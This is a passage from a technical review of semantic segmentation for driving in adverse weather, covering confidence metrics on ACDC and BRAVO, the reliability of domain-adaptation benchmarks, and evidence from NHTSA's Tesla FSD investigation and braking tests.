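ECE treats every labelled pixel alike, including those that no person could read. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool introduced uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU) with Dark Zurich to make use of its invalid masks, which mark such pixels. The network outputs a confidence for each pixel as well as a label, and any pixel below a chosen threshold counts as flagged. A flagged pixel is a true invalid (TI) if it lies inside the mask and a false invalid (FI) if it lies outside. For each class,

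UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

where TP, FP and FN now count only the pixels that the network didn't flag. If it flags nothing, UIoU equals the ordinary IoU.

Suppose an image contains 1,000 pixels of night sky, 700 of them readable and 300 invalid. A network labels all the readable pixels and 100 of the invalid ones as sky, and the other 200 as building. It labels nothing else as sky, so the IoU for sky is 800/1,000, or 80%. The next table compares two possible confidence maps for the same labels.

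| | TP | TI | FN | FI | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A flags 220 invalid pixels (180 of them mislabelled) and 50 readable ones | 710 | 220 | 20 | 50 | 93% |
| Map B flags 60 invalid pixels (50 of them mislabelled) and 150 readable ones | 640 | 60 | 150 | 150 | 70% |

Map A raises the score by 13 points and Map B lowers it by 10, although the labels are identical.

The result depends on the threshold, so ACDC uses average UIoU (AUIoU), the mean over many thresholds between 0 and 1. If the scores at three thresholds were 80%, 93% and 85%, the AUIoU would be 86%. Sakaridis and colleagues tested three kinds of confidence map on networks trained with ACDC's labels: a constant 100%, the softmax probability, and the true invalid mask, which serves as a reference ceiling. The results for DeepLabv3+ were:

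| AUIoU, % | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| True invalid mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

A perfect confidence map would add 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in rain and snow. Softmax confidence added nothing at night and lowered the score by two to three points in the other conditions. RefineNet showed the same pattern, while DeepLabv2 gained half a point at night. Training a network on the invalid masks didn't solve the problem either. An earlier method with a dedicated output for invalid regions scored 52.0% with its learned confidence and 53.0% with a constant confidence value.

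Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is a poor stand-in for confidence. Their results support that for finding unreadable regions, but AUIoU doesn't measure whether low confidence coincides with errors. If a network mistakes a clearly visible pedestrian for a pole with 40% confidence, every threshold above 40% turns those pixels into false invalids. These lower the score for person exactly as false negatives would, and the only benefit is fewer false positives for pole. For a planner, though, a wrong label with 40% confidence is much better than one with 99%.

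The averaging over thresholds also penalises well-calibrated confidence below 100%. A correctly labelled, readable pixel with 80% confidence counts as a false invalid at a fifth of the thresholds. The best possible confidence map contains only ones and zeros, so a network with excellent calibration can still score lower than a constant confidence of 100%.

### The BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar objects together. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) report in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* that it attracted nearly 100 submissions in two tracks. Track 1 allowed training only on Cityscapes, and Track 2 allowed a mix of up to seven driving datasets.

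Two of the six test sets contained real images. One was ACDC, and the other was a collection of road scenes with objects that belong to none of the 19 classes. The remaining four sets contained Cityscapes validation images that the organisers edited by adding raindrops on the lens, light flares or foreign objects, or by replacing the background of the road and sidewalk.

A "semantic" score combined mIoU with ECE and four measures of how well confidence separates right from wrong pixels. A second score measured whether foreign objects received low confidence. The final index was the harmonic mean of the two:

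BRAVO index = 2SO / (S + O)

where S is the semantic score and O the score for foreign objects. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An entry called PhyFea had the respectable semantic score of 66.3 but only 22.5 for foreign objects, which left it with an index of 33.6.

| Entry | Track | Semantic | Foreign objects | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-OOD (winner) | 1 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
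| PixOOD with DeepLabv3 | 1 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | 1 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| InternImage-OOD (winner) | 2 | 69.3 | 57.1 | 62.6 |

Both winners started from large pre-trained backbones. More labelled street datasets brought no visible benefit in Track 2, where the best entry scored 15 points below the best in Track 1. Across all submissions, the semantic score was uncorrelated with the score for foreign objects.

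In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) added a single linear layer to DINOv2 and fine-tuned the whole network on Cityscapes. They also varied the backbone and the decoder, which makes it possible to separate the effect of pre-training on accuracy from its effect on confidence. The comparison backbone, DeiT III, was pre-trained only on ImageNet-1K, a much narrower image collection than DINOv2's.

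| Backbone and decoder | mIoU, % | ECE, points | Errors above the threshold, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large, linear | 75.9 | 1.7 | 37.8 |
| DINOv2-Giant, linear | 77.6 | 1.8 | 37.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant, Mask2Former | 78.2 | 5.0 | 63.6 |
| DINOv2-Small, linear | 66.5 | 2.5 | 44.3 |
| DeiT III-Small, linear | 44.9 | 1.7 | 54.2 |

The last column gives the share of wrong pixels that lie above a threshold set so that 95% of the correct pixels lie above it. With DINOv2-Large, that share is 37.8%. In an image with 950 right and 50 wrong pixels, about 48 right ones and 31 wrong ones would fall below the threshold and be flagged, and the other 19 errors would go unnoticed.

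### More accurate or better calibrated

The two Small backbones in the table are the same size and were trained on Cityscapes in the same way. Broader pre-training raised mIoU by 22 points and helped confidence separate correct from incorrect pixels, but ECE was slightly worse. DINOv2 alone therefore can't explain the winning entry's good calibration. Kerssies and colleagues applied no correction and could not explain why all their linear models had such a low ECE.

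The decoder had a larger effect. With Mask2Former, which predicts whole regions and then classifies them, DINOv2-Giant reached the highest mIoU, but its ECE nearly tripled and its confidence stayed above the threshold on almost two-thirds of its errors. Choosing by mIoU alone would therefore have selected the network with the least reliable confidence on ordinary classes, although that network was also the best at detecting foreign objects.

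The ECE of 1.7 is an average over test sets that consist mostly of edited daytime images, so it doesn't show that the problem is solved in bad weather. If ACDC is one of five equally weighted sets, its own ECE could be as high as 8.5 points.

Comparisons with other BRAVO entries are also unreliable. SegFormer-B5 has an ECE of 30.7 points and one ensemble has 52.7, even though the ensemble's mIoU is 73.9%. A network that accurate can't be overconfident by 53 points, so its confidence values must have been far too low. Some teams rescaled their confidence values before submitting them, which could produce such a gap without making the values any worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

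Measurements on ACDC alone still show large calibration errors. *Semantic Prism* (2026) compares small Cityscapes-trained networks on reduced-size versions of the 406 validation images. The smallest SegFormer had an ECE of 10.6 points, and a Mask2Former network had 9.7. DDPS, a method based on image-generating diffusion models, had a higher mIoU than that SegFormer (48.4% against 46.5%) but a worse ECE, at 12.1. *Semantic Prism*'s own network had the lowest ECE, at 8.5. Its separate risk estimate identified wrong pixels better than softmax confidence did, but still assigned a low risk to some confident errors.

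Newer networks are clearly more accurate in adverse weather, and their confidence is often a better guide to which pixels are wrong. There is only weak evidence that their predicted probabilities are better calibrated. An accurate network with poor calibration may still make fewer confident errors than an inaccurate one because it makes fewer errors overall.

### Detecting an unfamiliar image

A car could also use confidence to recognise that a whole scene differs from the training data, for instance to hand over control in dense fog. De Jorge and colleagues averaged the confidence over each image and tested how well this average separated Cityscapes images from IDD and ACDC images. The small ResNet-18 did best, and networks with a higher mIoU generally did worse. Local temperature scaling and the grouped temperatures both improved the separation, even when fitted only on Cityscapes.

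De Jorge and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and detection. Part of it follows from the test. A network that segmented fog as well as sunshine should be equally confident in both, so its average confidence couldn't distinguish them. For a driving system, it is more useful to detect whether the segmentation is good enough to continue, and a foggy image that the network labels correctly needn't trigger a warning. Detecting foreign objects, as in BRAVO, is a different task, because none of the 19 labels is right for a sofa on the road.

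### Acting on low confidence in time

None of these measures includes distance, speed or time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second. If it starts braking after half a second and slows at 5 metres per second squared, which is plausible on a wet road, it needs about 26 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second squared, on snow, it needs about 55. If the model's confidence around a pedestrian drops only when she is 20 metres away, the warning is correct and improves the calibration score, but the car can't stop before reaching her.

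False alarms limit what the planner can do with an earlier warning. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct pixels flags about 100,000 correct ones in a two-megapixel frame. Many of these probably lie along the edges of objects, where a small error rarely matters, but a car can't brake for every flagged pixel. The planner has to determine which uncertain regions lie in the car's path and whether they persist from frame to frame. Neither ACDC nor BRAVO tests braking based on confidence maps.

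## How far the adaptation benchmarks can be trusted

Self-training with image pairs raised the ACDC score of a Cityscapes-trained SegFormer by up to 11 points, with no human labels for fog, night, rain or snow used in training. A developer who hopes for the same gain on other streets needs to know whether the researchers used such labels for anything else, and whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

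### Tuning on target labels

UDA methods train without target labels, but someone must still choose each method's settings, such as the learning rate or the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels. The easiest way is to try several values and score each one on labelled target images. Li and colleagues write that they tuned ICM on the ACDC validation images, and *BTSeg* compares its design choices on the same images.

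Adaptation studies often use target labels to select models. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, checked 49 papers on adapting image classifiers. Of the 35 with official code, 30 selected models by their accuracy on target labels, and three more used such labels in part. Six papers claimed to use specific label-free criteria, but the code for five used target labels and the code for the sixth used a different criterion from the one claimed. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), also on classification, notes that the models for all the methods in one of its comparisons were still selected by target accuracy.

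Unequal tuning can make new methods look better than they are. In papers from 2021, the average lead over DANN, an early adversarial method, was as large as 15.7 points on one task in a standard set of office-object photographs. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned every algorithm with the same search over 100 random combinations of settings, the largest lead on any of those tasks was only 5.6 points.

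They then selected models without target labels. One criterion, information maximisation, favours predictions that are individually confident but spread over many classes:

IM = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for image i, p̄ is the average of all the predictions, and H is entropy. This criterion can favor a network that is confidently wrong. Suppose half the pixels in a night image are sky and half are building. Network A labels them all correctly with 80% confidence, which gives IM = 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. Network B swaps the two classes with 99% confidence, so it gets every pixel wrong, but the criterion selects it because its IM is higher, at 0.69 − 0.06 = 0.63.

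In 1.36 million measurements, none of the three label-free criteria tracked target accuracy well, and one seemed to fall as accuracy rose. Selecting without labels reduced accuracy far more than the choice of algorithm did.

Researchers can also select a model by its accuracy on the source domain, where labels exist. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports that this works well for one classification algorithm, MCC, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 over 18 tasks. But in *SALUDA* (2023), a study of segmentation with laser scanners, selecting by source accuracy led to the version that had changed least from source-only training. On ACDC, the same rule could favour a network like HRNet, which did well on Cityscapes and very badly at night.

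Segmentation methods can be very sensitive to their settings. Wang, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, varied two settings for each of six methods that adapt a network from the game GTA5 to Cityscapes:

| Method | Worst mIoU, % | Best mIoU, % |
|---|---|---|
| AdvEnt | 6.9 | 43.7 |
| AdaptSegNet | 10.1 | 42.2 |
| FADA | 30.0 | 46.8 |
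| IntraDA | 32.4 | 44.0 |
| IAST | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| CBST | 45.3 | 46.9 |

FADA and CBST have similar best scores, but a developer without labels could lose 17 points with FADA and less than two with CBST. A results table with only the best scores does not show this difference. CBST's worst score is also higher than the best scores of three other methods. The size of the ranges depends partly on which values the researchers tried, so a developer who stays close to the recommended settings might lose less.

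Wang and colleagues found that studies of adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes usually report results on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, and that some use the same images to choose their settings. ACDC avoids this problem because its validation and test images come from different areas and its test labels are secret. ICM doesn't depend heavily on one of its main settings, the number of patches each image is divided into. With 16, 64 and 256 patches, its validation scores were 63.8%, 64.5% and 63.5%, all above the 62.6% without mixing.

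An ACDC test score can therefore be a fair measure of adaptation, but only when 406 labelled images are available for tuning. Labelling those images took about 1,340 hours, at 3.3 hours each. The 2021 tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, in which most methods failed, are closer to adaptation without target labels because the team kept the default settings.

### A few labelled images as the alternative

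A developer with some labelled target images can train on them instead of using them only to choose settings. Wang and colleagues argue that developers need such images in any case, because few would deploy a network without first measuring its accuracy in the target conditions.

On ACDC in 2021, a DeepLabv2 trained with 100 labelled images scored 47.1%, compared with 45.7% for FDA, the best UDA method. Sakaridis and colleagues take this as a sign of how much room UDA has to improve. Averages calculated from their class scores give a more mixed picture:

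| DeepLabv2, mIoU in % | Cityscapes only | FDA | 100 ACDC labels | 200 ACDC labels | 1,600 ACDC labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and vehicles (8 classes) | 38.7 | 47.3 | 40.1 | 42.8 | 48.8 |
| Setting (11 classes) | 37.4 | 44.6 | 52.2 | 54.1 | 60.0 |
| All 19 classes | 38.0 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

Training on 100 labelled images beat FDA overall because it did better on surfaces such as road, sidewalk and sky. On people and vehicles, FDA was seven points ahead and almost level with the network trained on all 1,600 labelled images. This is probably because every street image contains road and most contain sky, while 100 images include few buses or riders. FDA could learn those classes from thousands of labelled Cityscapes images. A developer who cares most about people and vehicles would have done better with FDA.

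The 100 labels would have taken one annotator about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. Newer UDA methods have brought DeepLabv2 above its 55.3% oracle, so the 2021 result no longer shows that a few labels beat adaptation. A fair comparison would also use newer training methods for the few-label network.

Wang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on GTA5 and Cityscapes. They held back 400 of the Cityscapes validation images for testing and drew up to 100 labelled images from the rest, repeating the split 30 times. They used the labelled images to choose settings for six UDA methods and, separately, to fine-tune the GTA5-trained network directly. With several dozen images, fine-tuning beat many of the UDA methods, although it used no unlabelled target images. All six methods predate the stronger self-training methods of recent years, and the test images showed only clear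 weather.

The two approaches can also work together. Englert and colleagues trained a DINOv2 network on computer-generated streets and then on 186 labelled Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the training set:

| | Without the 186 labels | With the 186 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No UDA | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| UDA | 81.5 | 85.1 |

The labels added 3.3 points without UDA, nearly twice as much as UDA added without labels. With both, the network reached 85.1%, matching the same network trained on all the Cityscapes labels. For a developer who can pay for a few hundred hours of annotation, labels are the better place to start, but UDA still adds about two points.

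### What adaptation adds to a foundation model

UDA papers usually compare against a network trained only on limited source data, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Englert and colleagues tested whether UDA still helps with a stronger baseline. They used DINOv2-Large throughout, varied the labelled source data, and adapted each network to unlabelled Cityscapes images with the self-training method VFM-UDA++. They also tested every network on WildDash 2, which was not used in training.

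| Labelled source data | Cityscapes, source-only | Cityscapes, UDA | WildDash 2, source-only | WildDash 2, UDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| BDD100K | 77.7 | 80.3 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | 73.9 | 74.7 |

UDA added 8.0 points on Cityscapes when GTA5 was the only source, and 1.8 points with the best mix of synthetic datasets. With three real datasets as the source, it lowered the score by 0.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

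Part of this decline is a ceiling effect, since a fully supervised network reaches about 85%. But the share of the gap to full supervision that UDA closed also fell, from about 60% with GTA5 alone to 34% with the best synthetic mix. Adding unlabelled images from BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, Dark Zurich and ACDC to the target data didn't help much either. It changed the Cityscapes score by half a point or less in two of the three synthetic settings, and by 1.4 points in the third.

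Two results favour UDA. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the source-only network's score by 3.8 points but the adapted network's by only 0.7, so UDA reduced the effect of a poor choice of source data. The adapted networks also scored higher than the source-only ones on WildDash 2 in every comparison, even where they gained nothing on Cityscapes. Englert and colleagues conclude that UDA is a useful fallback for large domain gaps, but not a key technology for automated driving.

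That conclusion comes from tests on a clear-weather target. The team trained on images from ACDC and Dark Zurich but didn't score any network on them. WildDash 2 contains some bad weather, but the paper gives only an overall score for that dataset. The experiment therefore can't establish whether a foundation model still benefits from UDA at night or in fog.

*Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Englert, Piva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, found only a marginal benefit when adapting a model with a large DINOv2 backbone from Cityscapes to Mapillary Vistas. Those target images also mostly showed clear conditions.

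Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, tested adaptation to adverse weather by training on ACDC's clear images with labels and its adverse images without labels. The camera and country therefore stayed the same. The table compares the MiT-B5 backbone with EVA02-CLIP, a foundation model trained partly on images with captions. DACS, DAFormer and MIC are self-training methods.

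| mIoU, % | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiT-B5, source-only | 70.9 | 36.4 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| MiT-B5, MIC | 79.6 | 53.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| EVA02-CLIP, source-only | 81.4 | 59.0 | 75.6 | 74.0 |
| EVA02-CLIP, DACS | 82.6 | 57.6 | 75.6 | 77.7 |
| EVA02-CLIP, DAFormer | 78.3 | 53.9 | 70.4 | 74.2 |

MIC raised the older backbone's night score by 17 points, although it also trained on larger image crops, which may explain some of the gain. Without any adaptation, EVA02-CLIP scored higher in every condition than the older backbone did with MIC. Adding DACS to EVA02-CLIP helped in snow and slightly in fog, made no difference in rain and lowered the night score. None of the four UDA methods tested with EVA02-CLIP improved its night score.

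The result at night matters most because there was plenty of room for improvement. It suggests that Englert and colleagues' findings may extend to adverse weather, but the evidence is limited. Each score comes from about 100 validation images. Schwonberg and colleagues kept the settings that each method's designers had chosen for other backbones, and DAFormer includes a loss term tied to features from the older ImageNet pre-training. They also couldn't combine MIC, the strongest method in their test, with EVA02-CLIP.

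ICM reached 75.7% with MIC and a DINOv3 backbone. Li and colleagues don't report how DINOv3 does on ACDC when trained only on Cityscapes, so readers can't tell how much of the score comes from adaptation.

### Small test sets and few runs

Papers on ACDC often present a gain of one or two points of mIoU as progress, but improvement in a single class can produce a gain that large. The night-trained DeepLabv3+ scored 8.3% on trucks at night. If it had scored 46.3%, still far below the rain-trained version's 67.7% in rain, its mIoU over the 19 classes would have risen by 38/19 = 2 points, from 59.2% to 61.2%, with every other class unchanged.

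Such jumps are plausible when a class is rare. In a test set with 12 trucks of equal size, finding or missing one changes the truck IoU by about eight points and the mIoU by 0.4. ACDC's 500 test images per condition aren't independent samples. The team recorded several days of video and selected frames at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, so neighbouring images can show the same fog bank or truck. Several recent papers report results on the Dark Zurich validation set, which has only 50 images.

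Per-class scores can show whether a gain depends on a chance result in one class. ICM's 1.9-point lead over WA2Net doesn't, because ICM scores higher on 14 of the 19 classes.

Training the same network twice also gives different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. In the validation experiments by Li and colleagues, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, and was 0.7 for the full method and 0.6 for the version without mixing. Mixing probably helps, but with so few runs the 95% interval for the gain is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 3.4 points.

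The table of test results in the same paper gives a single score per method and no measure of variation. If the standard deviation on the test set is also about 0.7, two runs of the same method would differ by at least half a point about 60% of the time.

Selecting results by score makes this worse. With the same standard deviation, a group that trained one method ten times and reported only the best run would report a score about 1.1 points above the method's average. That gain wouldn't make the method better, though the network from that run may be. Repeated use of the same test server has a similar effect across the field, because groups build on methods that scored well and abandon the rest. After enough rounds, some of the apparent progress may be specific to these 2,000 images, and the best way to check is to test on other images.

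### Testing ACDC-adapted networks on other images

ACDC covers one country, one type of camera and only intense, unmixed weather. Sakaridis and colleagues also chose the labelled images by hand to make the scenes as complex and varied as possible, so they aren't representative of what a driver meets in a year.

The 922 images of ACG, which Bruggemann and colleagues introduced with their method CMA, cover some of what is missing. BTSeg's gain on ACDC carried over to them, and *BTSeg* also reports scores for two other adapted networks with the same backbone:

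| mIoU, % | ACDC, all | ACG, all | ACG fog | ACG night | ACG rain | ACG snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, Cityscapes only | 59.3 | 40.2 | 54.1 | 28.0 | 47.6 | 41.3 |
| Refign | 65.5 | 48.1 | 54.2 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| CMA | 69.1 | 51.3 | 59.7 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| BTSeg | 70.5 | 51.8 | 61.4 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 50.4 |

The four networks rank in the same order on ACDC and ACG, and the overall gains of Refign and CMA are at least as large on ACG. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from repeated tests on one server. But all four networks scored 17 to 19 points lower on ACG. An ACDC score can help a developer compare such methods, but it greatly overstates how accurate they would be on more varied streets.

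The overall ranking also hides differences between conditions. Refign gained six points on ACDC but only 0.1 in ACG's fog. BTSeg and CMA are half a point apart overall, and CMA is ahead in snow, so the two are effectively tied.

ACG also has weaknesses. Some of its fog images probably come from the Zurich area, because its sources include Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving. It also draws on BDD100K, whose night labels are often wrong. Bruggemann and colleagues selected their images carefully, but any remaining errors would lower the scores of all four networks.

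Rankings on ACDC don't always carry over to other datasets when the methods or backbones differ more. Schwonberg and colleagues tested networks adapted to ACDC on Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas and BDD100K. The method SePiCo beat DAFormer by 2.0 points on ACDC but was 0.2 points behind on the other three datasets. MIC with MiT-B5 and the much older AdaptSegNet with EVA02-CLIP were almost level on ACDC, at 72.0% and 72.2%, but AdaptSegNet averaged 68.5% on the other three and MIC averaged 63.7%. Outside the target domain, the backbone mattered more than the adaptation method.

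### Overlap with pre-training data

Foundation models raise a further doubt, because their pre-training images may resemble the test images too closely. Schwonberg and colleagues left DINOv2 out of their study for this reason. DINOv2's developers used Cityscapes, among other datasets, to find similar web images for pre-training. No segmentation labels leaked, but the pre-training set may contain more streets like those in Cityscapes than an ordinary web collection would.

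This directly affects the results of Englert and colleagues, who used DINOv2 and scored it on Cityscapes. It could have raised their source-only scores and left less room for UDA to improve them. The effect on ACDC is probably smaller, because images chosen for their resemblance to Cityscapes should mostly show clear days, though they would still include many European streets.

The results for EVA02 suggest that overlap isn't the main reason foundation models do well in bad weather. In the *Rein++* comparison on ACDC, EVA02-Large did slightly better than DINOv2-Large when both were fully trained, and DINOv2 was far ahead only when both stayed frozen. People outside the teams that built the web collections can't easily check how many images of dark or snowy streets the collections contain.

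### Which comparisons hold up

The large differences can be trusted. Foundation models score tens of points higher on ACDC than the source-only networks of 2021. That gap is far too large to come from tuning, random variation or a single class, and several differently trained backbones show the same advantage. It is also clear that adaptation with image pairs improves a SegFormer, because the gains of 6 to 11 points reappeared on ACG.

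Differences of less than about two points between adaptation methods are not reliable unless the researchers repeated the training and used the same backbone for both methods. Most of the recent record claims therefore do not show that one method is better than another. Whether unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) still helps a foundation model in adverse weather remains an open question, and the answer would be more useful to developers than knowing which method holds the record.

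A study could settle it with data that already exist. It would need to follow these rules:

1. Compare four versions of the same network: source-only, with UDA, with a few labelled adverse images, and with both. All four should use the same backbone, image resolution and Cityscapes labels.
2. Fix the number of labelled adverse images in advance, for example at 0, 25 and 100, and count those used for tuning. At zero, the researchers must name their label-free criterion before they start.
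3. Give every version the same number of tuning attempts. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021), a paper on label-free tuning, also recommends publishing the search method, the range of settings and the code.
4. Train each version eight or nine times. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point.
5. Report the IoU and the number of objects for each class and condition, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives, since images from the same drive aren't independent.
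6. Upload to the ACDC server only after fixing all the settings, submit every run and report the average. Then test the same networks on ACG without further changes.
7. Repeat the comparison with a second backbone whose pre-training data nobody selected with the help of driving datasets.

Repeated training takes the most computing time of these rules, but it is feasible. BTSeg takes 48 hours to train on one graphics card, so eight runs would take 16 days, or four days on four cards.

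## Evidence from vehicles, test tracks and other sensors

Even a careful comparison on ACDC scores only still images. A car on the road processes video, has to plan and brake using the segmentation, and may have other sensors or a human driver as a backup. Evidence about these later stages comes from crash investigations, braking tests and datasets that record several sensors at once.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

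In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also added software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, that detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver.

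NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a stage that usually comes before any recall. By then the agency counted nine crashes, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, partly because it now included 2025 and 2026 models.

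Press accounts such as Ecoloauto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026) report one fatal crash and two crashes with injuries. The table in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of its investigation, lists one death and two injury incidents, but only one injury. The agency doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is safest to assume one death and at least one injury.

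In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The agency first described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but since March 2026 it has described it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. EA26002 is therefore largely about whether a system signals its own failures. In tests on ACDC, softmax confidence was only a partial signal of failure.

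Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, makes 24 requests of Tesla. Several concern the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA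 considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

The letter also quotes Tesla's publicity. The company wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who posted that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks Tesla whether each claim matches what the system can do.

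NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those for crash records and test results. The other answers were due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis and reported no recall from it.

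### What the crashes can establish

The nine crashes are good evidence that a camera-based system on public roads can lose its view without warning the driver in time. Calculating a failure rate would also require the distance driven with FSD in fog, dust or glare. If Tesla's cars had covered 10 million miles in such conditions, the rate would be one crash per 1.1 million miles. If they had covered a billion, it would be one per 111 million. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather, so even complete answers wouldn't provide that distance.

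The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA's investigation largely excludes two of ACDC's four conditions, rain and night. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear, and a footnote explains that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may clear darkness. The investigation therefore can't confirm or refute the ACDC result that networks trained on clear days did worst at night. Its closest match in ACDC is fog, since ACDC has no separate condition for glare or dust.

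The documents also don't show that segmentation caused any of the crashes, or describe how FSD's networks represent a scene. A system can lose a lead vehicle because the image has too little contrast, because a detector misses the vehicle, or because the tracking software drops it between frames. Such an error leads to a crash only if the driver's supervision also fails. Tesla checks the driver's attention mainly with a cabin camera, and Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate in poor lighting. Darkness can therefore weaken the driver's supervision as well as the driving system.

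### Braking tests in darkness and rain

On a test track, researchers know the number of attempts, which crash reports don't record. In 2019, AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove four mid-size cars with automatic emergency braking towards pedestrian dummies. In daylight at 20 mph, the cars hit an adult dummy crossing in front of them in 60% of runs. At night, the systems were ineffective.

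The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its first night ratings for pedestrian braking in 2022. Cars approached an adult dummy that was crossing the road or standing in their lane near the edge of the road, and only the headlights lit the track. Four of 23 models earned the top rating, and four earned no credit. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, has included pedestrians at night in its braking tests since 2018.

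In a 2022 analysis, IIHS also compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without pedestrian braking. The feature reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but made no detectable difference on dark roads without street lighting. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence about night driving than a list of crashes. The cars were older than those on sale today. Most combined a camera with radar, so the result applies to whole braking systems, not to cameras or segmentation.

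A later IIHS test suggests that darkness is only part of the problem. In 2025, the institute dressed a dummy in clothing with reflective strips and drove three cars towards it at 25 mph in the dark. Two of them hit it in more than four-fifths of the runs, although a human driver would have seen it more easily than a dummy in black. Such strips make a person look like a few bright bars, and a network trained on few such images may not recognise the person. This looks like distribution shift in cars on sale, but IIHS observed only how the cars behaved and couldn't identify the cause.

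In 2021, AAA simulated rain by spraying water onto the windshield while the car drove towards a stationary dummy vehicle on a dry track. The cars hit the dummy in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Halder and colleagues simulated falling drops but no water on the glass, so the two experiments cover different parts of real rain. Neither includes a wet road, which also lengthens braking distances. AAA's figures are for a vehicle target, and a pedestrian is smaller.

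### Weather limits for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its operator has to decide in advance which weather it may drive in. Engineers call the full set of permitted conditions the operational design domain, which can also include road types, speeds and times of day.

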